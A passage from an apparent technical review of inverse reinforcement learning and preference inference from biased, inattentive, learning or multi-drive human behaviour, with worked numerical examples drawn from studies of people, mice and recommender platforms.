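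The effect also appeared in small random environments, where every type of irrationality except a model of loss aversion had some setting that made inference easier than it was with a rational person, given enough data. Chan and colleagues also proved that, for some choices, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely, because how often the person makes mistakes shows how much better one option is.

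These advantages depend on a correct human model. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a large distant one. A learner that assumes they have seen both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good. But an approximately correct model was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. A learner that modelled someone as short-sighted did much better even with the wrong degree of short-sightedness, or the wrong formula for it.

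These experiments used only simulated people, each with a single known bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act irrationally when demonstrating a task to a robot, so that the robot can infer more from what they do. That might help with deliberate demonstrations, but most evidence about people's values comes from ordinary life, where biases are mixed and unlabelled.

### People who are still learning what they like

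People also make errors because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone new to films may watch comedies and documentaries for a few months before settling on thrillers. A human model that treats all these choices as equally informed will give the early ones too much weight.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person when the observer sees only the choices and the person also experiences the rewards. They first model the person as a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. In the long run, this person does about as well as if they had known the best option from the start.

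If a person is a no-regret learner, observing their choices is enough to find a nearly optimal action. The observer can predict that the person's last choice is best. After the first step, each of the observer's mistakes repeats one the person made a step earlier, so the observer's total regret exceeds the person's by at most 1 (if rewards lie between 0 and 1).

The observer can't recover the full reward function. Suppose the person watches a thriller every night. They have no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, and they also have no regret if they like all genres equally. These two reward functions are a fixed distance apart, so any guess must be at least half that distance from one of them. Observing more nights of thrillers doesn't reduce this error. This matters if the streaming service runs out of thrillers, because the observer won't know what to suggest instead.

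The second model is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is their current estimate of the rewards. The estimate converges on the true rewards, but the person still sometimes chooses inferior options, and those choices show how good the options are. For example, if β is 1 and thrillers, comedies and documentaries are worth 2, 1 and 0, a person who has learned these values will choose the three genres about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between the first two shares is 1, which is the difference in value between thrillers and comedies.

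The early exploration matters less as choices accumulate. If the person picked genres at random for the first 50 films and then chose as above for the next 950, the estimated difference between thrillers and comedies would be about 0.96 instead of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in this model, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as the person learns quickly enough. The error shrinks slowly for options the person rarely chooses, because the observer has few examples of them.

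The no-regret assumption is only that the person ends up doing well, whereas the Boltzmann assumption specifies how often they will make each mistake. The extra information the observer gets with the Boltzmann model therefore comes from that assumption as much as from the behaviour. If the person watches the occasional documentary for variety, the observer will wrongly treat those choices as a measure of how much they like documentaries. The observer must also know β to put the rewards on the right scale. Both models assume that the person has a fixed reward function, so neither fits someone who acquires a taste for thrillers by watching them.

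### Limited attention

People sometimes choose the worse of two options because they didn't notice the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split among raters comparing a language model's two answers implies that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that an even split may also occur when one answer is much worse but its flaw is hard to see, such as a plausible but false claim in the middle of a long explanation.

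Xing models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) as:

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would recognise after careful thought, and β is how much of that difference they notice. The term η covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a habit of picking the first answer. β can be different for every pair of answers, unlike in the usual Boltzmann model. A log-odds of 0.2 could mean a difference of 0.2 that the rater fully noticed or a difference of 2 that they mostly missed, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. When β is small, halving it also roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to find out which answer is better.

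Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when every majority is right. Suppose that answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The flaws in C are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A, so raters choose:

- A over B 60 percent of the time
- A over C 60 percent of the time
- B over C 88 percent of the time

In each case the majority prefers the better answer. But the Bradley–Terry model can give each answer only one score, and the best-fitting scores rank B above A because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. Training a system on these scores would train it to prefer the second-best answer. More votes of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

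It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes. The mismatch was small but larger than chance would produce, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Combining votes from many people and questions could produce the same pattern without any inattention.

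Response times and gaze may provide information about a person's judgements that choices alone do not. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was than the other, but response time was informative. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, although they may have looked at it because they were already leaning towards it. These judgements about angles had a known right answer, so researchers would still need to test whether response times are as useful for judgements about values.

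Attention can also vary between the features of one task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and sometimes moves it close to a laptop. The robot can't tell whether they don't mind coffee near the laptop or were too busy to think about it. In the paper's model of the person, each feature has a weight θ, for how much the person cares about it, and its own β, for how much attention they paid to it. Behaviour depends only on the product of θ and β, so when the product is close to zero, either number could be the reason.

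The proposed solution is for the robot to ask for more demonstrations when it is unsure about a feature. A feature that someone is controlling carefully should vary little between demonstrations, so the robot looks for features that vary a lot. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about, then gives the new demonstrations more influence over what it learns about that feature and less over what it learns about the others. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first uses a language model to judge which features people would normally care about. This adds a normative assumption that doesn't come from the person's behaviour.

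Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved its learned reward function slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, or only showed what it had learned so far, the reward function got slightly worse. Merker and colleagues had told the participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study shows that asking about the right feature can direct someone's attention to it, but not that the robot can tell whether someone has neglected a feature or really doesn't care about it.

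### Learning from several imperfect people

Another approach limits how large people's errors can be without specifying how they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a learner observes several people with the same objective and knows roughly how far each falls short of the best possible performance. For each person, the learner finds every reward function under which that person's shortfall is no larger than the stated limit. It then keeps only the reward functions that meet this condition for everyone. Observing another person can rule out more reward functions but cannot restore any that were already ruled out.

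In one test by Kim and colleagues, simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each traveller knew about only one. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled behaviour, hardly improved with more travellers. Judged by the rewards it inferred, truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.564 with one traveller and by 0.550 with twenty. With the new method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. Pooling failed because nearly everyone did the wrong thing at any given portal, and the maximum-entropy method treats common behaviour as a sign of high reward. The new method could combine what different travellers knew, even though none was close to optimal.

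The stated limits now take the place of a model of biases. If a limit is too strict, the learner will discard the true reward function, and if it is too generous, the person's behaviour will rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits by trial and error when nobody knows them, which requires a separate way to check whether the results are good. A developer can often run such a check for a robot or a language model that uses tools, but judging how far a person falls short of their own values is much harder without already knowing those values.

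### Which mistakes in the human model matter

Every model of a person is at least slightly misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how the person behaves. Some mismatches concern ordinary facts. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learning algorithm treats an unavailable action as available, it may infer that the person strongly preferred not to take it. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, labelling this as a choice assumes that reflexes express values.

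Long-term plans cause a further difficulty. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if small errors make it wrong on two days, it will have the worse record. Choosing the model with the more accurate predictions would then mean choosing the wrong values. Finer details of the person's behaviour might expose the error, since someone working towards a goal does a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that it is always enough. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely connected to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100.

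In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a later paper, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study mathematically which mismatches are harmless. A wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

The Boltzmann model also tolerates a wide range of errors that don't follow its formula. If the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, a learner with enough data will identify the best policy for that environment. The model is therefore reasonable for occasional lapses, such as those of someone who makes more mistakes when tired but still usually chooses well. It is a poor model of the habits and cravings that people most want help with. The late-night scroller, for example, chooses the worse action on nine nights out of ten.

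Other errors can be harmful even when they are tiny. Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward function. In the original bedtime example, with a discount factor of 0.9, scrolling had a total worth of 2 and putting the phone away 3.6. Now suppose the learner believes the discount factor is 0.89. The following rewards fit the person's behaviour perfectly by its reckoning:

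| | Learner's reward |
|---|---|
| Scroll | 2 |
| Put phone away | 181.6 |
| Rested morning | −200 |

The total for putting the phone away is 181.6 − 0.89 × 200 = 3.6, as before. But with the person's real discount factor it is 181.6 − 0.9 × 200 = 1.6, which is less than 2. An assistant that planned with these rewards and the correct discount factor would open the app every night. The example is a form of potential shaping, in which the changes to the rewards cancel only if planning uses the same discount factor as the shaping. When the learner moves a large amount of reward, a small difference between the two discount factors is enough to reverse the decision.

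This is a worst case, and few people would believe that anyone finds a rested morning that bad. A prior that favoured rewards near zero would make the learner very unlikely to choose these numbers. Skalse and Abate's theorems seem discouraging, but Chan and colleagues found approximate models of bias very useful, probably because the learner in their random environments chose among only 64 reward functions, none of them extreme. A learner with a slightly wrong human model may therefore do well if it starts with a good prior over what people could plausibly value, but that prior would have to come from something other than the behaviour the learner is trying to explain.

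## Splitting behaviour into separate drives

In most models of human error, a person has one reward function, and any behaviour it can't explain is put down to bias, inattention or chance. But some apparent inconsistency may come from having several drives. An employee who goes to a work dinner on Monday and ignores her phone on Tuesday could be following a wish for approval and then a wish for rest, without making a mistake on either day. Several methods therefore replace the single reward function with one for each drive, and estimate them all from the same behaviour.

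### Acting together and taking turns

If drives act together, every choice reflects a weighted sum of them all. Let Qₙ(s, a) be the total worth of action a in situation s according to drive n, and let wₙ be that drive's weight. The Boltzmann model then becomes:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Σ wₙQₙ(s, a))

The likelihood of a whole record is the product of these probabilities over all the choices in it.

If drives take turns, only one controls behaviour at a time, and the learner can't observe which. Let zₜ be the drive in control at step t. For any particular sequence of drives, the probability of that sequence and the observed actions together is:

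P(z₁) P(a₁ | s₁, z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) P(a₂ | s₂, z₂) × …

Each P(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ) is the ordinary Boltzmann formula for a single drive. The likelihood of the record is this product summed over every possible sequence of drives.

Suppose that the employee can stay at a dinner all evening, stay at home, or go for an hour. With β = 1, and with two drives that have equal weight or equal time in control, the models give:

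| | Worth for approval | Worth for rest | Chance if drives act together | Chance if they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evening | 3 | 0 | 21% | 37% |
| Stay at home | 0 | 3 | 21% | 37% |
| Go for an hour | 2 | 2 | 58% | 26% |

The compromise is the most likely choice when the drives act together and the least likely when they take turns.

These overall shares don't establish that she has two drives, since a single reward function that assigned the short visit a value 0.36 lower than the other options would also produce the last column. The order of her choices is more informative. Suppose whichever drive is in control has a 90 percent chance of staying in control the next evening. After she spends one whole evening at a dinner, a learner should be 95 percent confident that approval was in control and put the chance of another whole evening out at 61 percent instead of 37. Under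 a fixed reward function, the chance of a whole evening out would be the same every evening.

### Walking across a room

Someone crossing a cluttered room has to stay on course and avoid obstacles at the same time, so walking is a natural test for the weighted sum. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, treat each subtask as a module with its own reward function. They cite some independent evidence that people learn this way. In one experiment, people made choices with both hands at once and earned a separate reward for each hand. A model that learned separate values for the two hands described their choices better than one that didn't.

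Modules also make the calculation much smaller. Rothkopf and Ballard simulated a walker with three modules (following a path, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles), each with 121 possible situations. That makes 363 in total, whereas a single reward function covering every combination would need 121³, or almost 1.8 million. They gave the walker known weights that added up to 1 and tried to recover them from its movements. The typical error was below 0.15 for almost every set of weights they tried. The estimates were much worse when the scene contained fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles, because the walker encountered too few of the relevant situations.

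Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied an improved version to 25 students walking through a virtual room. They asked the students to follow a path on the floor and, depending on the condition, also to collect blue spheres, avoid red cubes, or both. In their model, the worth that one object adds to a step is:

Q = r × γᵈ

Here r is the reward for that kind of object, d is the object's distance after the step, and γ is the module's own discount factor. The model adds up these amounts for every object in the room. The method estimates r and γ by trying many combinations of discount factors and finding, for each one, the rewards that make the observed steps most likely. It then keeps the combination that fits best.

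To check whether the modules were really separate, Zhang and colleagues took each student's target weight from the condition without obstacles and their obstacle weight from the condition without targets. They averaged the two path weights, then compared the results with estimates from the condition that included everything:

| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, from the simpler conditions | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
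| Weight, from the full condition | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Discount factor, from the simpler conditions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Discount factor, from the full condition | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The discount factors imply that an obstacle five steps away has about 14 percent of its full influence, while a point on the path at the same distance has about 72 percent. The close match between conditions is better evidence for the split than a good fit within one condition would be, because it shows that the modules carried over to a new combination of tasks. But these are averages over all the students, so the differences for individuals could be larger. The weights also weren't stable for objects that the instructions made irrelevant.

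In new arrangements of the room, the model's predicted direction differed from the student's by an average of 18 degrees when the only task was to follow the path, and by 27 or 28 degrees in the other conditions. Bayesian IRL without modules was wrong by 51 to 60 degrees. It had to learn about a very large number of situations from only a few hundred steps, so the comparison shows that modules help when data are scarce, but is weaker evidence that people's minds contain them. The estimated weights also contributed fairly little, since a version that gave every relevant object a reward of 1 or −1 and estimated only the discount factors had errors at most three degrees larger. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to have come from knowing which objects mattered, and the researchers had given that information to both the students and that version of the model.

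The headset also tracked the students' eyes, but the model predicted only where they walked. Nearly half of their fixations were on neither the path nor any object. The students may have been attending to things that had little effect on their route.

### Mice that switch goals

Animals provide most of the evidence on drives that take turns. Researchers in this area call the reward function in control at a given moment an intention. Early multiple-intention IRL methods sorted whole episodes into groups and assumed that the intention never changed within an episode. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, allow it to change at any step. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), works as follows:

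1. Choose a number of intentions. Start with arbitrary reward functions and assume that an intention usually persists from one step to the next.
2. For every step, calculate the probability that each intention was in control, using the actions before and after it as well as the action itself.
3. Re-estimate the switching probabilities, and fit each reward function to the steps at which its intention was probably in control.
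4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The method fits a reward function by inverting the Boltzmann formula. Suppose that, under one intention, a mouse at a junction turns left 88 percent of the time and right 12 percent. With β = 1, turning left must be worth ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, more than turning right. If 1.5 of this difference comes from the places a left turn leads to, the remaining 0.5 is immediate reward.

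Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to recordings of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. For the ten mice whose access to water had been restricted beforehand, a model with two intentions best balanced fit and simplicity. One intention was to go straight to the water, which dominated early on, and the other was to return to the entrance, which gradually took over. In ten mice whose water had not been restricted, the first intention was to linger and explore. The intentions probably correspond to something real in the mice, since thirst changed them as expected. The names are less certain. Zhu and colleagues call the return to the entrance "tired", but a mouse might also go there because it feels safer.

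HIQL predicted the thirsty mice's behaviour better with two intentions than with one. It also did better than dynamic IRL, which lets the weights on several reward functions drift smoothly over time. Zhu and colleagues infer that animals switch abruptly between goals. That may be right, but part of HIQL's advantage does not come from switching, because it also did better in a simulated test where each method had only one reward function. For the maze data, Zhu and colleagues ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the run that best predicted the held-out recordings, which probably inflates the results.

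In a second task, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked, and the working spout changed whenever a mouse was getting most of its choices right. HIQL divided their behaviour into three intentions. Under "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just worked and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86 percent of the time. Under "exploration", it tended to switch spouts whether or not the last one had worked, and it chose correctly 56 percent of the time. Under "disengaged", it usually stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure, and it chose correctly 64 percent of the time.

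The disengaged state looks more like a lapse of attention than a drive. HIQL keeps β fixed, so it can represent such a lapse only as a reward function that assigns the spouts nearly equal rewards.

HIQL also assumes that the chance of switching depends only on the current intention, which doesn't fit a mouse that gets less thirsty with every drink. SWIRL, an IRL method that Ke and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets switches depend on the animal's location and rewards depend on its recent history. But the maze has 127 locations, so a history of even two locations means tracking 127², or 16,129, combinations.

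*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the animal has done so far. In each round of the method, called PRISM, the network gives every intention a weight at every step. PRISM multiplies this weight by the probability of the observed action under that intention, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives weights of 0.7 to seeking water and 0.3 to going home, and the mouse makes a turn that has a probability of 0.2 if it is seeking water and 0.8 if it is going home. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the revised probability that the mouse was going home is 63 percent. PRISM then trains the network to produce these revised probabilities, refits each intention's reward function with every step weighted by that intention's revised probability,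 and starts another round.

On 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, PRISM found intentions to seek water, go home and explore, the same three that SWIRL had found. Using three reward functions instead of one raised the average log-likelihood of held-out steps from −0.87 to −0.65, which means the typical probability that the model gave to a mouse's actual move rose from 42 to 52 percent. Guessing at random among the four possible moves would give 25 percent.

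This gain is probably overstated, because the network receives each action before it sets the weights for that step. If there were four intentions and each always produced a different move, the network could select the one that matched the move it had just received, and the model would seem to predict perfectly. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching in the maze, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

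They also ran a test in which they knew the true goals. A simulated agent tried to reach a destination, but every barrier it met made it more likely to give up and go back. For giving up, PRISM's error in the value of the recovered behaviour was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for HIQL and 6.74 for a single reward function. For reaching the destination, the single reward function did slightly better than PRISM, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40. Splitting the behaviour therefore helped mainly with giving up, the goal that the single reward function captured poorly.

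### Choosing the number of drives

Adding another reward function almost always improves the fit, so a learner needs a rule for when to stop. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule that penalises extra parameters, an additional intention has to raise the total log-likelihood by more than half the number of new parameters multiplied by the logarithm of the number of observations. In the maze, a reward function consists of 127 × 4 = 508 numbers, and PRISM's recordings contain 119,000 steps, so a new intention would have to improve the fit by about 0.025 per step. The fourth intention improved it by 0.056 per step and the fifth by another 0.044, so the rule would favour at least five.

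Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions because the maze had two obvious goals, adding more intentions brought smaller gains, and three was also the number used for SWIRL's main results. Zhu and colleagues had found that the same rule favoured two for mice from the same experiment, although they had prepared the recordings differently. For the spouts, the rule supported two and three intentions about equally, and they chose three because it made more biological sense. Other methods choose the number automatically, but Zhu and colleagues report that these often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. They see setting the number by hand as an advantage because it lets researchers decide how finely to separate intentions.

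Sheng and colleagues faced a similar choice with recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The fit was still improving at six intentions, but they presented results for four (approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling) because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. The segments were consistent across objects and settings, so the method found a real pattern. But most of these intentions are stages of one job. If the description of the situation included whether the gripper was holding something, a single reward function for moving the object could explain why people first reach for it and then carry it.

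The mice might also have a single objective. In the homeostatic theory, water is worth more to a thirstier animal. If the learner knew how thirsty a mouse was, one reward function could explain why the mouse goes to the water at first and home later. The number of intentions a learner finds therefore depends partly on what its description of the situation leaves out.

Different splits can also fit behaviour equally well when drives act together. The employee's two drives made her three options worth 3, 3 and 4 in total. She would make exactly the same choices if she had only one drive, a liking for short visits, that made the short visit worth 1 more than either alternative. The two explanations would lead to different predictions if a colleague offered to visit her at home, which might satisfy both drives but wouldn't be a short visit to a dinner. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this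 ambiguity by deciding in advance that one module would respond only to targets, another only to obstacles and the third only to the path. It is much harder to say in advance what a wish for approval responds to.

### Learning what values mean and how people weigh them

Learning the meaning of each component separately also limits the ambiguity. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. Experts compare courses of action by one value at a time, for example by judging which of two routes is more sustainable. The learner infers a reward function for each value from these comparisons, then infers how each individual weighs the values from the choices they make.

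In their example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the short route and −5.4 for the motorway, so they take the motorway even though it is slower. An observer who didn't know their weights and saw only this choice could infer only that their weight for efficiency is less than about 2.7 times their weight for sustainability. Choices between other routes would narrow the range, unless the faster routes were also nearly always more sustainable. The weights also depend on the units. If the sustainability scores were twice as large, the same choices would imply that efficiency had four times the weight of sustainability.

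Because the components have agreed meanings, it is easier to compare two people's weights or predict choices in a new setting. But the method requires people to share an understanding of each value, which is more plausible for fuel use than for fairness. It also assumes that a person's values can be added together and that the person chooses rationally according to them. If someone drives fast out of impatience and later regrets it, the method would count their impatience as a high regard for efficiency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated the method in two simulated settings, one involving firefighters and the other a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They leave testing how well the model represents human decisions to future work.

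### Which drives a person endorses

In simulations, these methods can recover known weights and goals reasonably well. With real behaviour, they have recovered the subtasks of walking, the stages of moving an object, and a few goals of mice, mostly in settings where the researchers already had a good idea of what to expect. The researchers did not try to separate a person's wish for approval from their affection for a friend, two motives that may produce much the same behaviour.

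Even a correct split wouldn't show which drives a person endorses. For the late-night scroller, a method like HIQL might find an intention to open the app and another to go to bed, and when each tends to take over. That would help predict a bad night. But choosing which intention to follow still requires a normative assumption, and some models assume that one process represents the person's real interests. The split does at least give the person something specific to judge, which is whether they want the intention to open the app at midnight to have any influence at all.

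## Telling impulse from considered judgement

One way to decide which of a person's drives to follow is to assume that two processes produce their choices. A fast process, which psychologists often call System 1, responds to whatever is immediately appealing. A slow process, or System 2, reflects the person's own view of what is good for them. In their work on media platforms, Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that the slow process's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and they treat the fast process as an obstacle to them.

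Working out what the slow process favours is what Kleinberg et al. call an inversion problem, in which a learner must infer a state of mind from behaviour.

### When longer use means less benefit

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person consumes one item after another, such as videos or potato chips. After each item, there is a probability q that the person would, on reflection, still benefit from another. As long as they would, each item is worth v on average, but it also takes up time worth W that they could have spent on something else.

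Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the fast process, in which case the person automatically takes the next one. They can stop only after an item that doesn't have this pull. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average:

- items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the person wants, and the second covers the extra ones they consume after they have had enough. Each extra item brings no benefit and leaves the person worse off by W.

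Suppose the party guest from the start of this report gets a value of 1.5 from each chip they want, and could spend the time it takes to eat one talking to friends, which is worth 1. They want five chips on average, so q is 0.8. The host could also offer salad, which is worth the same per mouthful, but the guest wants more of it.

| Bowl | p | Wanted | Extra | Total eaten | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
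| Plain chips | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Salty chips | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very salty chips | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Salad | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

A host who measured only how much of each food a guest ate would think the very salty chips and the salad were equally good for the guest, although the salad is worth seven times as much to them.

If the host made the chips saltier still, so that p was 0.75, the guest would eat three extra chips and the benefit would be −0.5. In the model, the slow process decides whether to approach the bowl at all and can predict what will happen there, so the guest would stay away. As the host added salt, consumption would rise from five to six to seven and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises consumption leaves the person with no benefit. They suggest that this is why people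 who suddenly delete their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that appeals to the fast process may also be better. Suppose saltier chips taste better, so v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as p rises from 0 to 1. The guest then does best when p is about 0.55, eating about six chips and getting a benefit of 4. The guest eats the most when p is about 0.87, but gets no benefit from those nearly twelve chips.

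The host in this example aims only to make people happy, as does the platform in the model. The model shows that a platform could harm its users just by treating use as a measure of benefit, though advertising revenue could make the harm worse.

### What a platform would have to observe

Session length can't distinguish the salad from the very salty chips, so a platform needs other evidence, such as people's answers about how much they meant to consume. If a guest meant to eat five chips but ate seven, the two extra imply that p is about 0.67. The platform shouldn't simply minimise regret about overeating, though, because a guest who eats nothing has none.

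A platform could also ask people how satisfied they are after each session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. But comparing long and short sessions can mislead. Among guests who eat more than about six of the very salty chips, those who eat more benefit more on average, because long sittings more often come from a large appetite than from a lapse. More salt would still make all of them worse off. The platform therefore also needs to check how satisfaction changes when it changes the content.

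Some behaviour also helps distinguish impulse from considered judgement. If a change makes sessions longer but leads fewer people to visit, the content may have become more moreish. Interruptions help because they give the slow process a chance to take over. If many people leave when the app suggests a break, they had probably already had enough. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Each of these inferences relies on an assumption about how the design feature affects people, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

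Kleinberg et al. recommend comparing behaviours that are more and less automatic, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. They describe an audit of Facebook in which Agan and colleagues compared two of its algorithms. The algorithm that ranks posts put posts by Black friends lower for white American users, and did the reverse for Black users, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet when asked, people valued the two groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. Together these results are fairly good evidence that the ranking algorithm had learned from a fast process that its users didn't endorse.

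Automatic behaviour produces the most data, which makes considered judgement harder to identify. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour would help, but as Kleinberg et al. point out, even the most deliberate behaviour on a platform may be somewhat biased. Estimating what people would choose with no automaticity requires a mathematical model of how bias changes as people deliberate more, but psychologists have mostly studied only the direction of such effects.

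### Inferring two reward functions

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the fast process takes over. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, from 2019, instead assumes that people can override it with effort. For example, someone on a diet is choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The fast process values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while the slow process values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. Overriding the fast process carries a penalty of ψ times the fast-process value given up. Kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ overall and the donut −1, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is no more than 2.

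The fast process also discounts the future more steeply. Suppose ψ is 3 and a reward tomorrow counts for 0.99 of its value in the slow process but only 0.6 in the fast one. Today the person takes the donut, since kale is worth −2 and the donut −1. But if they are ordering tomorrow's snack, kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut −0.99, so they order kale.

The paper simulates such a person walking around a grid that contains one donut and one kale smoothie. From a distance, they take a detour around the donut to reach the kale, but if they start close to the donut, they eat it. Ordinary IRL assumes a single rational planner, so it can explain eating the donut only by inferring that the person likes donuts. This error persists even with 50 walks from every starting square and the correct discount factors. An assistant that relied on this inference might offer the person a donut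 when they had no food in front of them. The offer would leave them worse off, because they would have to either eat the donut, which the slow process counts as a loss, or make an effort to refuse.

The adapted algorithm looks for two reward functions at once. For each candidate pair, it works out the compromise the person would reach between them, then keeps the pair that makes the observed steps most probable. In the simulations, it correctly found that donuts were rewarding only to the fast process. This is possible because the fast process has little influence when rewards are distant, so the detours mainly reflect the slow process, whereas what the person does next to the donut reflects both.

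The algorithm also has to assume something about whether the fast process anticipates being overruled later. If the fast process doesn't, the person has to make an effort at every step away from the donut, and keeps well away from it. If it does, the person walks past just one square away. A learner that wrongly assumed no anticipation made the same mistake as ordinary IRL, while one that wrongly assumed anticipation still got the order of preferences right. Nobody knows which version describes people better. In the paper, the algorithm was tested only on simulated choices and was given the true discount factors, which it would have to estimate when observing a real dieter.

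### Using the timing of return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), separate the processes by what happens after a session ends. They assume that a moreish session may soon bring someone back but that its pull fades quickly, whereas real benefit continues to bring people back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a person visits is a baseline μ plus a contribution from every past visit:

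rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂d))

Here d is the time since that visit, α₁ is the average number of further visits it triggers directly through immediate pull, and α₂ is the number it triggers through benefit. The effect of immediate pull fades at rate β₁, and the effect of benefit fades at a slower rate, β₂.

Suppose that time is in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Someone watches either a clickbait video, with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, or a useful skiing lesson, with these numbers reversed:

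| | Added visits per day, immediately | Added visits per day, one day later | Total visits triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Skiing lesson | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Each video triggers half a visit in total, so a platform that counted return visits would rate them equally. The platform can distinguish them only by when people come back.

Agarwal and colleagues describe each video by a list of known features and each person by two lists of unknown weights, one for pull and one for benefit. They prove that the pattern of visits is compatible with only one set of weights and fading rates, and that the usual statistical estimate converges on it with enough data. Once the platform has the weights for benefit, it can rank videos by those alone. The proof requires that:

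- the two effects fade at different rates
- pull and benefit depend on the videos' features in a known, linear way
- the videos a person sees vary enough to reveal every weight, but stay the same for at least one short interval
- what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before

The last condition probably fails on most platforms, where each visit changes what the person sees next. The theorem also shows only that there are two effects with different speeds, so calling the slower one "benefit" is again a normative assumption.

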